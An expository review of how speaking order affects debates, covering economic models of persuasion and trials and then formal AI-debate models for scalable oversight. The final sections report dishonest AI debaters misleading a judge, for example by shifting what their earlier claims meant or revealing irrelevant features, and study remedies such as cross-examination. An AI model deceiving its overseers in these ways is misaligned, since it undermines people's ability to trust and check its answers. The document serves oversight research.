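Letting the second speaker always win when the arguments are 4 and 5 also helps stop a debater who should lose from winning. Suppose debater 1 holds only 2 and 4, so he should lose. If 2 were the only winning reply to 4, he could safely open with 4, because he holds 2 himself. The judge prevents this by also accepting 5 as a reply to 4. Similarly, she accepts 4 as a reply to 5 to stop a debater who holds only 1 and 5. A debater who foresees these replies does not use the opening.

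All of this assumes that the second speaker knows the facts and tries to win. If the builder answers with room 4 because he has forgotten about the report on room 2, the judge will wrongly conclude that room 2 is faulty.

Pragmatics is the study of what people understand beyond the literal content of a remark. The philosopher Paul Grice explained much of it with a cooperative principle, under which listeners assume that the speaker shares their aims in the conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, show why this assumption does not carry over to speakers who want to persuade. Suppose an election has ten voters, and someone who knows all their views says that three of them support candidate A. If the speaker is a friend, the remark suggests that the three are typical and A will probably win. But it is weak evidence if the speaker would promote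 A whatever the facts, because he may have picked out the only three supporters.

A judge can't assume that debaters are cooperating with her, so Glazer and Rubinstein look for another principle to explain how she interprets their arguments. They treat the rules of interpretation as if a designer had chosen them to minimise the judge's mistakes, given how little she can take in. They do not claim that anyone designed the rules people actually use. Their approach shows that an apparent fallacy, such as giving different weight to equally good replies, can help the judge make fewer mistakes.

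The same idea works with a single speaker. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that limiting a speaker's choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative. In one interpretation of Fishman and Hagerty's model, given by Glazer and Rubinstein, a speaker has several equally reliable signals and can show only one. The listener does best to put the signals in a fixed order and infer from the one she sees that all the earlier ones were unfavourable.

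Suppose a speaker has five reports on a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and each report is right 70% of the time. If the listener ignores which report he shows, a favourable one raises her belief only to about 55%, since he could almost always have found one. If she expects him to show the first favourable report in order, then report 1 raises her belief to 70%, report 2 leaves it at 50%, and report 3 lowers it to 30%. The third report is as strong as the first, but showing it reveals that the first two were unfavourable.

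Heckett and Conitzer use an even more arbitrary preference. Their politician is weighing two economists' examples about the minimum wage, and she could announce that examples from countries with seven-letter names will impress her more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with the minimum wage, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies.

In these cases, the judge can announce in advance which evidence will count for more. In a sequential debate, the value of a reply also depends on the opening argument. For example, argument 4 is the only reply that beats argument 3, but it is useless against argument 1.

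### Whether the judge would keep to the rule

A judge who hasn't committed to a rule in advance can still follow the best sequential rule, because under Glazer and Rubinstein's strategies, each verdict in the table is her best guess. This is a sequential equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing strategy at any point and the judge's beliefs fit the way the others play.

Each debater names his lowest-numbered winning argument, or his lowest-numbered argument if none wins. If debater 2 answers argument 1 with argument 2, debater 1 therefore has only a 20% chance of deserving to win. If debater 2 answers with argument 3 instead, the judge can infer that debater 1 also holds argument 2. Debater 1 must then hold {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} or {1, 2, 4, 5}. He deserves to win in three of these four cases, so the judge rules for him with 75% confidence.

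Only 14 of the 20 possible exchanges occur, and after 11 of them the judge knows who deserves to win. Apart from the two exchanges just described, she is unsure only when argument 1 is raised in reply to argument 3, in which case debater 1 has a two-thirds chance of being right. Each of these three uncertain exchanges accounts for one of the three mistakes.

The judge also needs a belief about exchanges that should never happen. Suppose debater 1 opens with 3 and debater 2 replies with 5. If debater 1 held both 1 and 2, he would have opened with 1. If debater 2 held either of them, he would have named it instead of 5. These inferences cannot both be right, so at least one debater has departed from the expected play. Glazer and Rubinstein complete the equilibrium by having the judge believe that debater 1 holds 1, 2 and 3, which again agrees with the table.

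Another equilibrium seems more natural but is much less accurate. Debater 1 names the first aspect he holds. Debater 2 names the next aspect he holds after that one, or his own first aspect if he holds none after it. The judge assumes that any aspect a debater skipped belongs to his opponent. She counts each side's aspects and rules for debater 1 if he is ahead or tied.

Debater 1 then wins whenever he holds aspect 1, because the judge always finds at least as many aspects on his side. That causes five mistakes: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. He also wrongly wins with {2, 3} and wrongly loses with {2, 4, 5}, which makes seven mistakes in total. Order still matters. For instance, the first speaker always wins between arguments 1 and 2.

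If the debaters expect the judge to count skipped aspects, counting them becomes her best response, so announcing the table still helps.

The result is more general when there is only one speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) prove that if the listener can only accept or reject a request, and the number of states is finite, she could follow every optimal rule in equilibrium. They give the example of a television producer who wants a guest with strong views. A candidate may be a hawk or a dove (20% each), a pretender who can imitate either (30%), or an ignorant person who can only stay silent (30%). The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, and its only mistake is inviting pretenders.

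If pretenders imitate hawks and doves equally often, a candidate who gives a dovish opinion has a 4/7 chance (about 57%) of being a real dove, and the producer would still want to invite the candidate. If pretenders always imitated doves, the chance would be only 40%, and she would change her mind. So even in this case, the listener keeps to the rule only if the speaker chooses a suitable strategy from among those that are equally good for him.

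The theorem fails when the listener has a third option. Suppose she gains 1 for matching her decision to the state, loses 1 for a mismatch, and can take a safe action worth 0. The speaker always prefers decision 1, then decision 2, then the safe action. In state 1, he can show only evidence A. In state 2, which has probability 60%, he can show A or B.

If the listener has to give a fixed response to each piece of evidence, she does best to promise decision 2 after B and the safe action after A. The speaker then shows A only in state 1. But when she sees A, she knows the state is 1 and would rather choose decision 1. If the speaker expected her to do that, he would show A in both states. A judge who could split an award or decline to rule might also be tempted to break such a promise.

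*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a more general condition under which a promise adds nothing. Roughly, after any small change to the optimal rule, the speaker must still have a best response that would have given the judge her best result under the original rule. The condition fails if a slight change can make him switch abruptly to a response that hurts her. The theorem does not cover problems in which the responses form a set of Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone), so it does not directly settle the case of two debaters. For sequential debate, the evidence is Glazer and Rubinstein's direct check of one optimal rule.

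### Rules that people can state

In practice, nobody could justify the best sequential rule to the losing side. A rule stated in everyday terms is easier to explain but less accurate. One such rule, in Glazer and Rubinstein's example of five capitals, requires the second speaker to answer with a city from the same region. Bangkok and Manila are in the Far East, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels are not.

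This rule makes seven mistakes. The first speaker wrongly wins if he has only Bangkok and Manila, because his opponent has no Far Eastern city to reply with. He wrongly loses in the six states where he has one Far Eastern city and two others, because his opponent then has one city in each region and can always reply. A single debater who must show two cities from the same region would win in all six states by naming his two cities outside the Far East. This is the main reason the single-debater rule makes only four mistakes.

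Stating the rule in everyday terms also makes the order effect larger. Being in the same region is a symmetric relation, so if Manila is in Bangkok's region, then Bangkok is in Manila's. If two cities share a region, each counters the other and the second speaker always wins; otherwise, neither counters the other and the first speaker always wins. Speaking order therefore determines the winner for all ten pairs. The same is true of a rule that requires a neighbour in reply, the kind of reply that students in Glazer and Rubinstein's surveys tended to prefer.

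A rule based on a ranking avoids this, because two cities can't each rank above the other. But debater 1 then wins exactly when he holds the top-ranked aspect, and the judge makes ten mistakes. The table below compares these rules with the optimal ones.

| What counts as a winning reply | Mistakes | Pairs decided by order | States the first speaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule from *Debates and Decisions* | 3 | 4 | 17 |
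| Alternative optimal rule | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| One of the next two aspects on a circle | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| A neighbour on a line | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| An aspect from the same region | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| A higher-ranked aspect | 10 | 0 | 16 |

The principle of consistency concerns arguments, so a rule can satisfy it without treating the debaters equally. Under the circle rule, the order of speaking never changes which of two arguments wins, but the first speaker wins in only 11 states when he deserves to win in 16. The neighbour and same-region rules also favour the second speaker.

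### Equal debaters in unequal roles

In the five-aspect model, the most accurate procedure gives different roles to otherwise equal debaters. Drawing lots to decide who speaks first gives them equal chances without adding mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein do not discuss this remedy, but their model shows how often the draw would decide the case.

Under their best rule, changing who opens changes the winner in only six of the 32 states, all with a score of three to two. Whoever speaks first wins in four of them, and whoever speaks second wins in the other two. In each, one order leads to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one. Suppose only rooms 1 and 2 are faulty, so the builder should win. If the homeowner opens with room 1, the builder cannot answer with room 2, which is also faulty, and the homeowner wrongly wins. If the builder opens with room 3, the homeowner could defeat him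 only with a fault in room 4, which has none, so the builder wins.

The alternative is to make the roles equal by having both debaters speak at once. Under the balanced circle rule, this raises the number of mistakes from three to five. Luck also matters more, because the outcome depends on how the debaters guess in ten states, compared with six where it depends on the lot.

A debater who loses one of the six cases could fairly complain that he would have won if the speaking order had been reversed. The judge could address this by holding the debate in both orders. The two verdicts would agree in the other 26 states and be right in all of them. But she might then have to hear four arguments, and she could instead ask one debater to prove a majority with only three.

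## Who gains from speaking second when the judge reasons about motives

In the five-aspect model, the debaters can show very little evidence, and the judge tells them in advance how she will decide. In a trial, by contrast, each side can call every relevant witness it has, and the judge makes no promises about which evidence will win. She has to infer from each side's choices what it may be holding back. Both sides take this into account when choosing their evidence, and the second speaker chooses after seeing what the first has shown.

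### When silence counts as an admission

If the homeowner and the builder could each present all five surveys, and the judge knew this, whichever of them was right could prove his case. The judge could then rule against a side that didn't prove its case, and it wouldn't matter who spoke first.

The reasoning also works when the judge has more than two possible decisions. Suppose she awards the builder more money the more rooms she believes are sound. A builder with five sound rooms would show all five. The judge could then infer that anyone who showed fewer had at most four, so a builder with four would show all four to avoid being confused with builders who had fewer. The same reasoning applies to three, two and one, so the judge can conclude that if a builder shows nothing, all his rooms are faulty. Economists call this unravelling. *The first and last word in debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann,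 2020) traces it to a 1981 article by the economist Paul Milgrom.

Unravelling can fail if the judge does not know what evidence exists. An innocent person may have no alibi because nobody happened to see him, and a judge who hears no alibi can't tell this case from guilt. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, call this partial provability. They prove that order is irrelevant as long as no possible set of witnesses is a subset of another. In that case, a debater who calls every witness shows the judge exactly which set exists. But if one set is a subset of another, a defendant who has only the smaller set can't prove that he isn't hiding the other witnesses.

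### A trial with shared witnesses

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, the defendant wants an acquittal and the prosecution wants a conviction, whatever the truth. Both know the facts and can call the same witnesses, roughly as if each side had to disclose its witnesses to the other. Witnesses cannot lie, but some only narrow down what happened. The first speaker must call at least one witness. The second speaker may call others, repeat a witness or call nobody. The judge then convicts if the probability of guilt is above a standard of proof, d. With d = 0.6, she regards a wrongful conviction as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

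Such a game often has several equilibria, so D'Agostino and Seidmann compare whole sets of them. A player prefers one order if every equilibrium under that order is at least as good for the player as every equilibrium under the other, and some equilibrium under it is strictly better than some equilibrium under the other. In many games, nobody prefers either order by this test. Both orders always have an accurate equilibrium, in which the judge reaches the verdict she would reach if she saw every witness, so any preference has to come from less accurate equilibria that may also exist.

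The paper's main theorem shows that neither side can prefer to speak first, though both can prefer to speak second. It also shows that the judge can prefer one order to the other only when both sides would rather speak second.

To prove the first part, D'Agostino and Seidmann take any equilibrium in which a debater speaks first and construct another in which he speaks second and wins in at least the same cases. His best equilibrium as second speaker is therefore at least as good for him as his best as first speaker. The same is true of his opponent, and one side's best equilibrium is the other's worst, so the debater's worst equilibrium is also at least as good for him when he speaks second.

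They prove the second part with an example that has four states and three witnesses. It works for a range of probabilities, including these:

| State | Probability | Truth | Available witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 10% | Innocent | 1 |
| i2 | 30% | Innocent | 1 and 2 |
| i3 | 30% | Innocent | 2 |
| g | 30% | Guilty | 1, 2 and 3 |

Witness 1 rules out i3, witness 2 rules out i1, and witness 3 proves guilt. The standard of proof is 60%.

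Suppose the defendant speaks first. In i1 he has to call witness 1, because he has nobody else. In one equilibrium, a guilty defendant also calls only witness 1, and the prosecution adds nothing. The judge can't tell these two cases apart, and guilt is three times as likely as i1, so she puts the probability of guilt at 75% and convicts in both. In i2 and i3, the defendant calls everyone he can and she acquits him. A guilty defendant could try to pass for a defendant in i2 by calling witness 2 as well, but the prosecution would then call witness 3. This prospect deters him, so the prosecution doesn't have to call witness 3.

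The prosecution cannot do the same if it speaks first. Suppose it calls only witness 1 in both i1 and g. A guilty defendant can now reply with witness 2, and the prosecution has no turn left to call witness 3. This works only if the judge convicts whatever the defendant replies. But a guilty defendant can make any reply that a defendant in i2 can, so the prosecution could also open with witness 1 in i2 and be sure of a conviction. The judge would then convict in i1, i2 and g, although only 43% of those defendants are guilty, so on at least some of the evidence she would be convicting below her own standard. The prosecution therefore has to call witness 3 when the defendant is guilty, and every verdict is right.

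The defendant's chance of acquittal is 70% when the prosecution speaks first. When the defendant speaks first, it is 70% in the accurate equilibrium and 60% in the other. Each side would rather speak second. The judge wants the prosecution to go first, as it does in common-law trials. Mock-trial experiments that present fixed evidence in two orders cannot detect this effect, because it comes from how each side chooses its evidence.

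However, the wrongful conviction depends on both sides being indifferent between their options in state g, where the prosecution wins whether or not it calls witness 3 and the defendant loses whatever he does. If the prosecution always called witness 3 when it could, the judge would know that a defendant with only witness 1 was innocent. One refinement of equilibrium selects the accurate outcome, but it requires the losing side to present all the evidence, which D'Agostino and Seidmann find implausible in a trial. Their theorem identifies mistakes that are possible under one order but not the other, but it doesn't show how often courts make them.

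D'Agostino and Seidmann also offer a political example. Before the second US presidential debate of 2012, a recording leaked in which Mitt Romney said that 47% of voters paid no income tax. Barack Obama did not mention it until his closing remarks. Romney had presumably prepared an answer, and by waiting, Obama avoided having to show that he could rebut it. They acknowledge that viewers' short memories could also explain why the tactic worked.

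### Letting the defendant choose the order

In Italian criminal trials, the defendant can suggest who presents first. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that a defendant who has seen the evidence is never better off choosing the order than always speaking second, and may even be worse off than if he always spoke first. The judge is never better off letting him choose than fixing either order.

Letting the defendant choose when to speak doesn't help, because the judge may treat an unexpected request as suspicious. In the example, suppose the judge expects him to speak first and, if he asks to speak second, convicts unless the evidence rules out guilt. A defendant in i1 cannot rule it out with witness 1, so he gains nothing by asking. Defendants in i2 and i3 would lose the acquittal they already have. Every defendant therefore speaks first, and the wrongful conviction remains. D'Agostino and Seidmann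 prove that every outcome possible under a fixed order remains possible when the defendant chooses.

Letting defendants choose when to speak can also create new mistakes. In another of their examples, defendants speak first in one innocent state and second in all other states, including another innocent one. The judge convicts everyone who speaks second. If the defendant always had to speak first, the judge would reach the right verdict in every state.

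### Claims that an opponent can refute

D'Agostino and Seidmann leave out speeches because trial rules restrict them. A speech can help the judge if the opponent can refute it. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) look for ways the judge can interpret speakers and reach correct conclusions even when she knows very little about their preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is necessary if she knows that the speakers want different decisions, because whenever she is about to draw a mistaken conclusion, one of them has a reason to correct her.

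In the trial example, the judge could have the defendant first say which state he is in, then believe him unless a witness contradicts him. An innocent defendant would tell the truth, and no witness could contradict him. If a guilty defendant claimed to be innocent, the prosecution would call witness 3. The judge would make no mistakes, even though the defendant in i1 can't prove his innocence.

This simple rule fails if the sides swap roles. The prosecution could then claim guilt in every state, and no innocent defendant has a witness who can rule it out. Order matters here because only one side's false claims can be refuted. The variant of the five-aspect debate in which the first speaker lists three aspects works the same way, because the second speaker can always expose a false item.

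### Whether to use the stronger argument

When a debater can show only one of his arguments, the judge may infer something from his choice. Suppose a debater may have a weak argument, a strong one, both or neither. He has the weak one 60% of the time if he is right and 40% if he is wrong, and the strong one 80% of the time if he is right and 20% if he is wrong. In either case, having one argument doesn't change his chance of having the other. The judge starts out 50% confident that he is right, and she knows which argument he would pick if he had both. The table shows her confidence after hearing him, with the frequency of each case in brackets.

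| What he shows | If he gives precedence to the weak argument | If he gives precedence to the strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 60% (50% of cases) | 27% (22% of cases) |
| Strong argument | 73% (22% of cases) | 80% (50% of cases) |
| Nothing | 14% (28% of cases) | 14% (28% of cases) |

A debater known to prefer his strong argument hurts his case when he shows the weak one, because the judge infers that he had nothing better. Her average belief is 50% whether he prefers the strong argument or the weak one, so a debater who values every percentage point equally has no reason to choose one policy over the other. But if each point below 50% hurts him twice as much as a point above it helps, he does better by preferring the weak argument. He also does better that way if he cares only about getting her belief above 50%, because he succeeds in 72% of cases instead of 50%.

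Chen and Olszewski (2014), in *Effective Persuasion*, reach a similar conclusion for two debaters who speak in turn. The first speaker should give precedence to the weaker argument, and the second should answer a weak argument weakly and a strong one strongly. This result requires that the debaters be loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and that each further gain above the judge's starting belief, or loss below it, matter less to them than the one before.

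With the same numbers, the right reply depends on the opponent's argument. Suppose a weak argument from the other side has lowered the judge's belief to 40%. If the debater gives precedence to his own weak argument, he brings her belief back to 50% in 48% of cases. Giving precedence to his strong argument could raise it to 73% in 44% of cases but would leave it at 20% in another 24%, which gives a loss-averse debater a reason to prefer the weak one.

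Suppose a strong argument has lowered the judge's belief to 20%. Neither policy can raise it above 50%, so the debater is choosing only between losses. A strong reply brings her back to 50% in 32% of cases, while giving precedence to the weak reply never gets her above 40%. Because each further loss hurts him less than the last, he should take the greater risk for the chance of full recovery.

These recommendations apply when the debater has to leave something out. In a trial where he could have shown both arguments, the judge may wonder why he didn't.

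### Conclusions that are easier to defend

One side may have an advantage because of the conclusion it defends. Spiegler (2000), in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias in Multi-Issue Decision Problems*, discusses a politician who wants to introduce two taxes, one on capital income and one on inheritance, to make the tax system more efficient. An opponent replies that an inheritance tax alone could also be efficient, though nobody is proposing that smaller reform. This reply is also an objection to the current system, which has neither tax, yet people tend to hear it as an argument for leaving things as they are.

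In Spiegler's explanation, debaters argue by giving examples, and a second example of the same advantage adds nothing. If one side would win a separate debate on each tax in a package, it also wins the debate on the whole package. The status quo wins when the arguments are otherwise equal. The explanation does not involve strategy or speaking order.

Suppose first that either tax would be efficient without the other. In a debate on inheritance tax alone, both sides can cite an efficient system, because opponents can point to one that taxes only capital income. The status quo wins the tie. It wins the debate on capital income tax for the same reason, and therefore wins on the package. Now suppose that an inheritance tax alone would be efficient but a capital income tax alone would not. The arguments about the package don't change, because the full reform and the current system each still have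 an efficient alternative, so the status quo still wins.

Spiegler proves more generally that only the arguments against each package affect the result. This depends on allowing debaters to contradict themselves when they discuss the taxes separately. The opponent of reform uses the inheritance-only system as an example in one debate and argues against it in the other. If the rules forbid this, arguments in favor of each package can decide the debate instead.

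People who want a change usually speak first, and the defender of the status quo replies. An observer could therefore mistake the status quo's advantage for an advantage of speaking second.

The side claiming that one thing causes another can have an advantage too. In an example from *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. It does not, but ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. The school points to job experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA in general but correlated with it among people who earn the same. The employee can explain this pattern only by concluding that experience and the degree both affect pay.

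An employer who knows that the degree has no effect on earnings has a harder task. If he tells the employee only about ability, degrees and earnings will still be correlated among equally able people, because social skills affect both. He has to reveal every common cause before the employee will accept that the degree has no effect. He would have to do this even if he spoke before the school, so his task is harder mainly because of what each side is trying to establish.

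### Experts who want to look right

Advisers often care less about the decision than about looking well informed when the truth comes out. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) study experts with this motive in *Information aggregation in debate*. Their model has two possible states. Each expert has a private opinion that is right with a known probability, and each speaks once in front of the others.

Suppose earlier speakers have made one answer 75% likely, and an expert who is right 70% of the time privately favors the other. She has to conclude she is probably mistaken, so she repeats the prevailing view to protect her reputation. Listeners know she would have said the same thing whatever her private opinion, so they learn nothing from her.

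Hearing the least expert person first lets her speak before anyone can intimidate her. The Talmud prescribes a similar order for capital cases in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where the lesser judges spoke first. But Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this order is not always best with four experts. Suppose A is right 62.5% of the time, B 64.3%, C 73.5% and D 83.3%, and that both states are equally likely at the start.

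If A and B agree, their answer becomes 75% likely. C cannot credibly disagree, so his statement carries no information. If D then disagrees, the judge follows D. This is a mistake if C privately agreed with A and B, because the three of them together outweigh D.

The judge can avoid the mistake by hearing D before C. D's disagreement lowers the probability from 75% to 37.5%. C can then report his opinion honestly, and if he agrees with A and B, the probability rises to 62.5%. The judge now decides as well as she would if she knew all four opinions.

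For any four experts, some speaking order achieves this, but the right order depends on how their abilities compare. With five experts of nearly equal ability, no order may work, because once the first two agree, the other three repeat their answer even if they all privately disagree. Replacing an expert with a better one can make the decision worse, because the better expert leads more of the others to withhold their own views.

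If the two states are equally likely at the start, the judge can solve the problem by collecting every opinion before anyone hears the others. This works less well if one state already looks much more likely, because a weak expert will then name that state regardless. A stronger expert who speaks first can bring the probabilities close enough to even for the weaker one to be honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen also suggest that when opinion leans one way, people strongly opposed to that side may be the only credible speakers.

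### When speaking first is better

The theorem that no debater can prefer to speak first depends on both sides having the same witnesses. In criminal trials they may not have the same witnesses, partly because the prosecution can't compel the defendant to testify. D'Agostino and Seidmann give three examples in which the first speaker can have the advantage when the two sides have different witnesses.

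In one case, the judge learns something from a particular side's ability to call a witness. If the first speaker calls a witness available to both sides, the second speaker can no longer show that he could have called her too, because the rules let him recall any witness who has already appeared. In another case, the advantage arises because only the first speaker must present something.

Being free to adapt a reply can hurt the second speaker. He will call whichever witness helps him most in the case at hand, and the judge knows this, so his choice in one case affects what she concludes when he chooses differently in another. He might do better overall if he could commit in advance to a less flexible way of replying. D'Agostino and Seidmann show that speaking first leads to the same outcomes as making that commitment. So even a debater who doesn't know what witnesses the other side has,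 and who therefore seems to have the most to gain from waiting, may prefer to go first.

Limits on how much each side may present have a similar effect. D'Agostino and Seidmann find that debaters who share all their witnesses can still prefer to speak first if they cannot call them all. The cost of presenting evidence also matters. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), two people who want to push the judge's belief in the same direction must pay to disclose what they know. The judge may be better or worse off hearing them in turn than at the same time.

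The models support different answers about order because they make different assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect of speaking order |
|---|---|
| The side that is right can always prove it | None |
| Both sides share all witnesses and may call every one, but cannot always prove their case | The second speaker may gain, and neither side can prefer to speak first (D’Agostino and Seidmann) |
| The two sides have different witnesses | Either speaker may gain (D’Agostino and Seidmann) |
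| Each side may show one of five aspects, and the judge uses an optimal rule | The first speaker wins in 17 or 19 of 32 states (Glazer and Rubinstein) |
| Experts want to look well informed | Early speakers can silence later ones, and the best order depends on their abilities (Ottaviani and Sørensen) |

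## Turn order and unequal roles in formal models of AI debate

In most of the economists' models, a judge who saw all the evidence would know how to decide. AI researchers also want to cover questions that would be too hard for her to work out even then. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. In the simplest models, the debaters can compute anything. The judge applies a fixed test to what they say and draws no conclusions from their motives, so order can matter only because the later speaker knows more.

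### What taking turns can settle

Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes and Bob argues that it is no. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. Alice wins if there is a statement that passes the judge's test. If Bob may reply, she wins only if there is a statement that passes the test for every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition for Alice to win.

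Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Their proof uses a textbook theorem that any such problem can be rewritten as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions with an easy test at the end. One debater chooses the values for the "there is" conditions, and the other chooses those for the "for every" conditions.

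One of their examples is counting the primes below some large number, say a billion. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 30 challenges only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add and subtract. Bob has the harder job, because he needs to know each time which half is wrong.

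Changing the order of speaking can change the question that a debate answers. Suppose a host has invited a vegan and a wheelchair user to dinner. The town has a vegan café up a flight of stairs and a steakhouse on the ground floor. Alice names a restaurant, Bob names a guest, and Alice wins if that guest could eat there. If x is the restaurant, y the guest and H the judge's test, the two orders settle these questions:

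- Alice first: ∃x ∀y H(x, y). Is there a restaurant that suits every guest?
- Bob first: ∀y ∃x H(x, y). For every guest, is there a suitable restaurant?

Bob wins the first debate and Alice wins the second. Both verdicts are correct, but a host who wants to book one table needs Alice to go first.

When a debate has only two turns, their order also limits which problems the judge can settle, whatever test she uses. Σ₂P is the class of problems she can settle when the "yes" side opens, and Π₂P is the class when the "no" side opens. Complexity theorists expect neither class to contain the other. In longer debates, who opens hardly matters, because the judge can ignore the first turn. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits she has to read, and notes that changing who starts alters this number by at most one.

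### When both debaters commit at once

In the 1990s, Ran Canetti and, independently, Alexander Russell and Ravi Sundaram defined S₂P, a class of problems for debates in which each side makes one statement without hearing the other's. A problem is in S₂P if the judge has a polynomial-time test for which the correct side always has a winning statement, whatever the other side submits.

Suppose the question is whether the cheapest route to Bali goes through Singapore. There may be too many combinations of flights for the judge to search. Each debater gives her one route, and she adds up the fares and checks whether the cheaper one stops in Singapore. The debater who is right submits the cheapest route, which the opponent can't undercut even after seeing it. A debate of this kind therefore gives the same verdict whoever goes first, which is why S₂P is contained in both Σ₂P and Π₂P.

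In the dinner debate, by contrast, neither Alice nor Bob has a safe choice if they choose at the same time, and the contest becomes matching pennies. The half mistakes in the simultaneous five-aspect debate have the same cause. Simultaneous debate protects the judge from order effects, but she can no longer settle questions that require a reply tailored to what the first speaker said. She can still settle many others, because S₂P includes every problem with an easily checked proof of "yes", since she can ignore Bob, and every problem with an easily checked proof of "no".

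Debate with several simultaneous rounds recovers all of PSPACE. If both debaters speak in every round, the judge can ignore Bob in the odd rounds and Alice in the even ones. This restores turn-taking, so who goes first matters again. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous moves may make the game noisier and harder for AI systems to learn, because the best strategy may require choosing at random.

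Making debaters commit to part of their case in advance can also reduce the advantage of speaking second. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to the judge, an image classifier. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The table shows how often the honest program won.

| Pixels revealed | The liar's claim | Honest program opens | Liar opens |
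|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can change during the game | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Fixed in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Can change during the game | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Fixed in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Going second helped the honest program by 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed, but by only about three when the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

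### Debates that reveal one feature at a time

The pixel game is close to what Kovařík and Carey call a feature debate. Each debater first commits to an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. They then take turns truthfully revealing features of the world, N each, with the first to reveal chosen at random. The judge updates her belief correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

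The debate reaches the correct answer if that answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the other does, so it makes no difference who goes first. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the question is whether all 20 doors of a building are locked, and each debater may report five features of the building. All the doors are locked, but the judge starts by giving each door an even chance of being locked. The honest debater reports five locked doors, and the other debater talks about the colour of the paint. The judge then puts the chance that the remaining 15 doors are locked at 1 in 32,768, so the false answer wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's turns by revealing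 an apparent problem that takes one or more further features to explain away.

The judge of the locked doors ends up with the same wrong belief in either order. In other debates, the verdict depends on who speaks last. Suppose the judge has to decide whether the number of faulty switches in a factory is odd, and she believes that faults are rare when there are actually a great many. Each time a debater reveals another fault, she becomes almost certain of the opposite answer. The last speaker can therefore choose the judge's verdict by either revealing one more fault or mentioning something irrelevant.

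Kovařík and Carey treat a large order effect as a warning sign. Let δ be the difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders when both debaters play optimally. Any answer between those beliefs is then optimal to give, so the error can be at least δ/2. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a debate can also be badly wrong with almost no order effect, as in the locked-doors example.

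The judge can also be misled when the pieces of evidence are independent and their order makes no difference. Suppose one side has two pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds in its favour by four, and the other side has ten that each double the odds in its favour. If each side may present only two, the judge ends up with odds of 16 to 4 in favour of the first side, even though all twelve pieces together favour the second side by 64 to 1.

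Kovařík and Carey review earlier work on argument in logic, computer science and law, but not the economics of debate. Their model has the same kind of arguments as Glazer and Rubinstein's, but the judge infers nothing from a debater's choice of reply, so order matters only because the last speaker can adapt.

Feature debates also leave out claims about things the judge hasn't seen, and Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate. If debaters could make and challenge them, both examples would become easy. The honest debater could ask which door is unlocked, and the judge could try it. With 1,024 switches, the debaters could first disagree about whether each half contains an odd number of faults, then about whether a quarter does, and reach a single switch after ten challenges.

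### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Challenges of this kind work only if the debaters can't change what their claims mean. In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could escape by exploiting ambiguity (*Writeup*). When an opponent attacked one part of their argument, the dishonest debaters said they had meant something else. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from just after it made the claim and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, and copies can't communicate with each other.

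A dishonest debater must then either work out every detail of his story beforehand, which lets the honest debater go straight to the flaw, or leave the details open and risk his copies contradicting one another. Because the copy has to answer using only what an earlier speaker knew, the debater can no longer change what an earlier claim meant in response to a new attack.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Such a solution is too long for Alice to state in full, but Bob can question separate copies of her about separate entries. Their answers will be consistent only if they all use the same complete solution. Bob looks for a few entries that conflict, and the judge checks only those. This result assumes that Alice can find an exponentially long solution if there is one and that Bob can find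 the conflict if there is not, so both need unlimited computing power. The result also requires real copies of Alice, which a developer can make by restoring a saved version of an AI system. With people, the team could only approximate this, for example by having two partners play each side.

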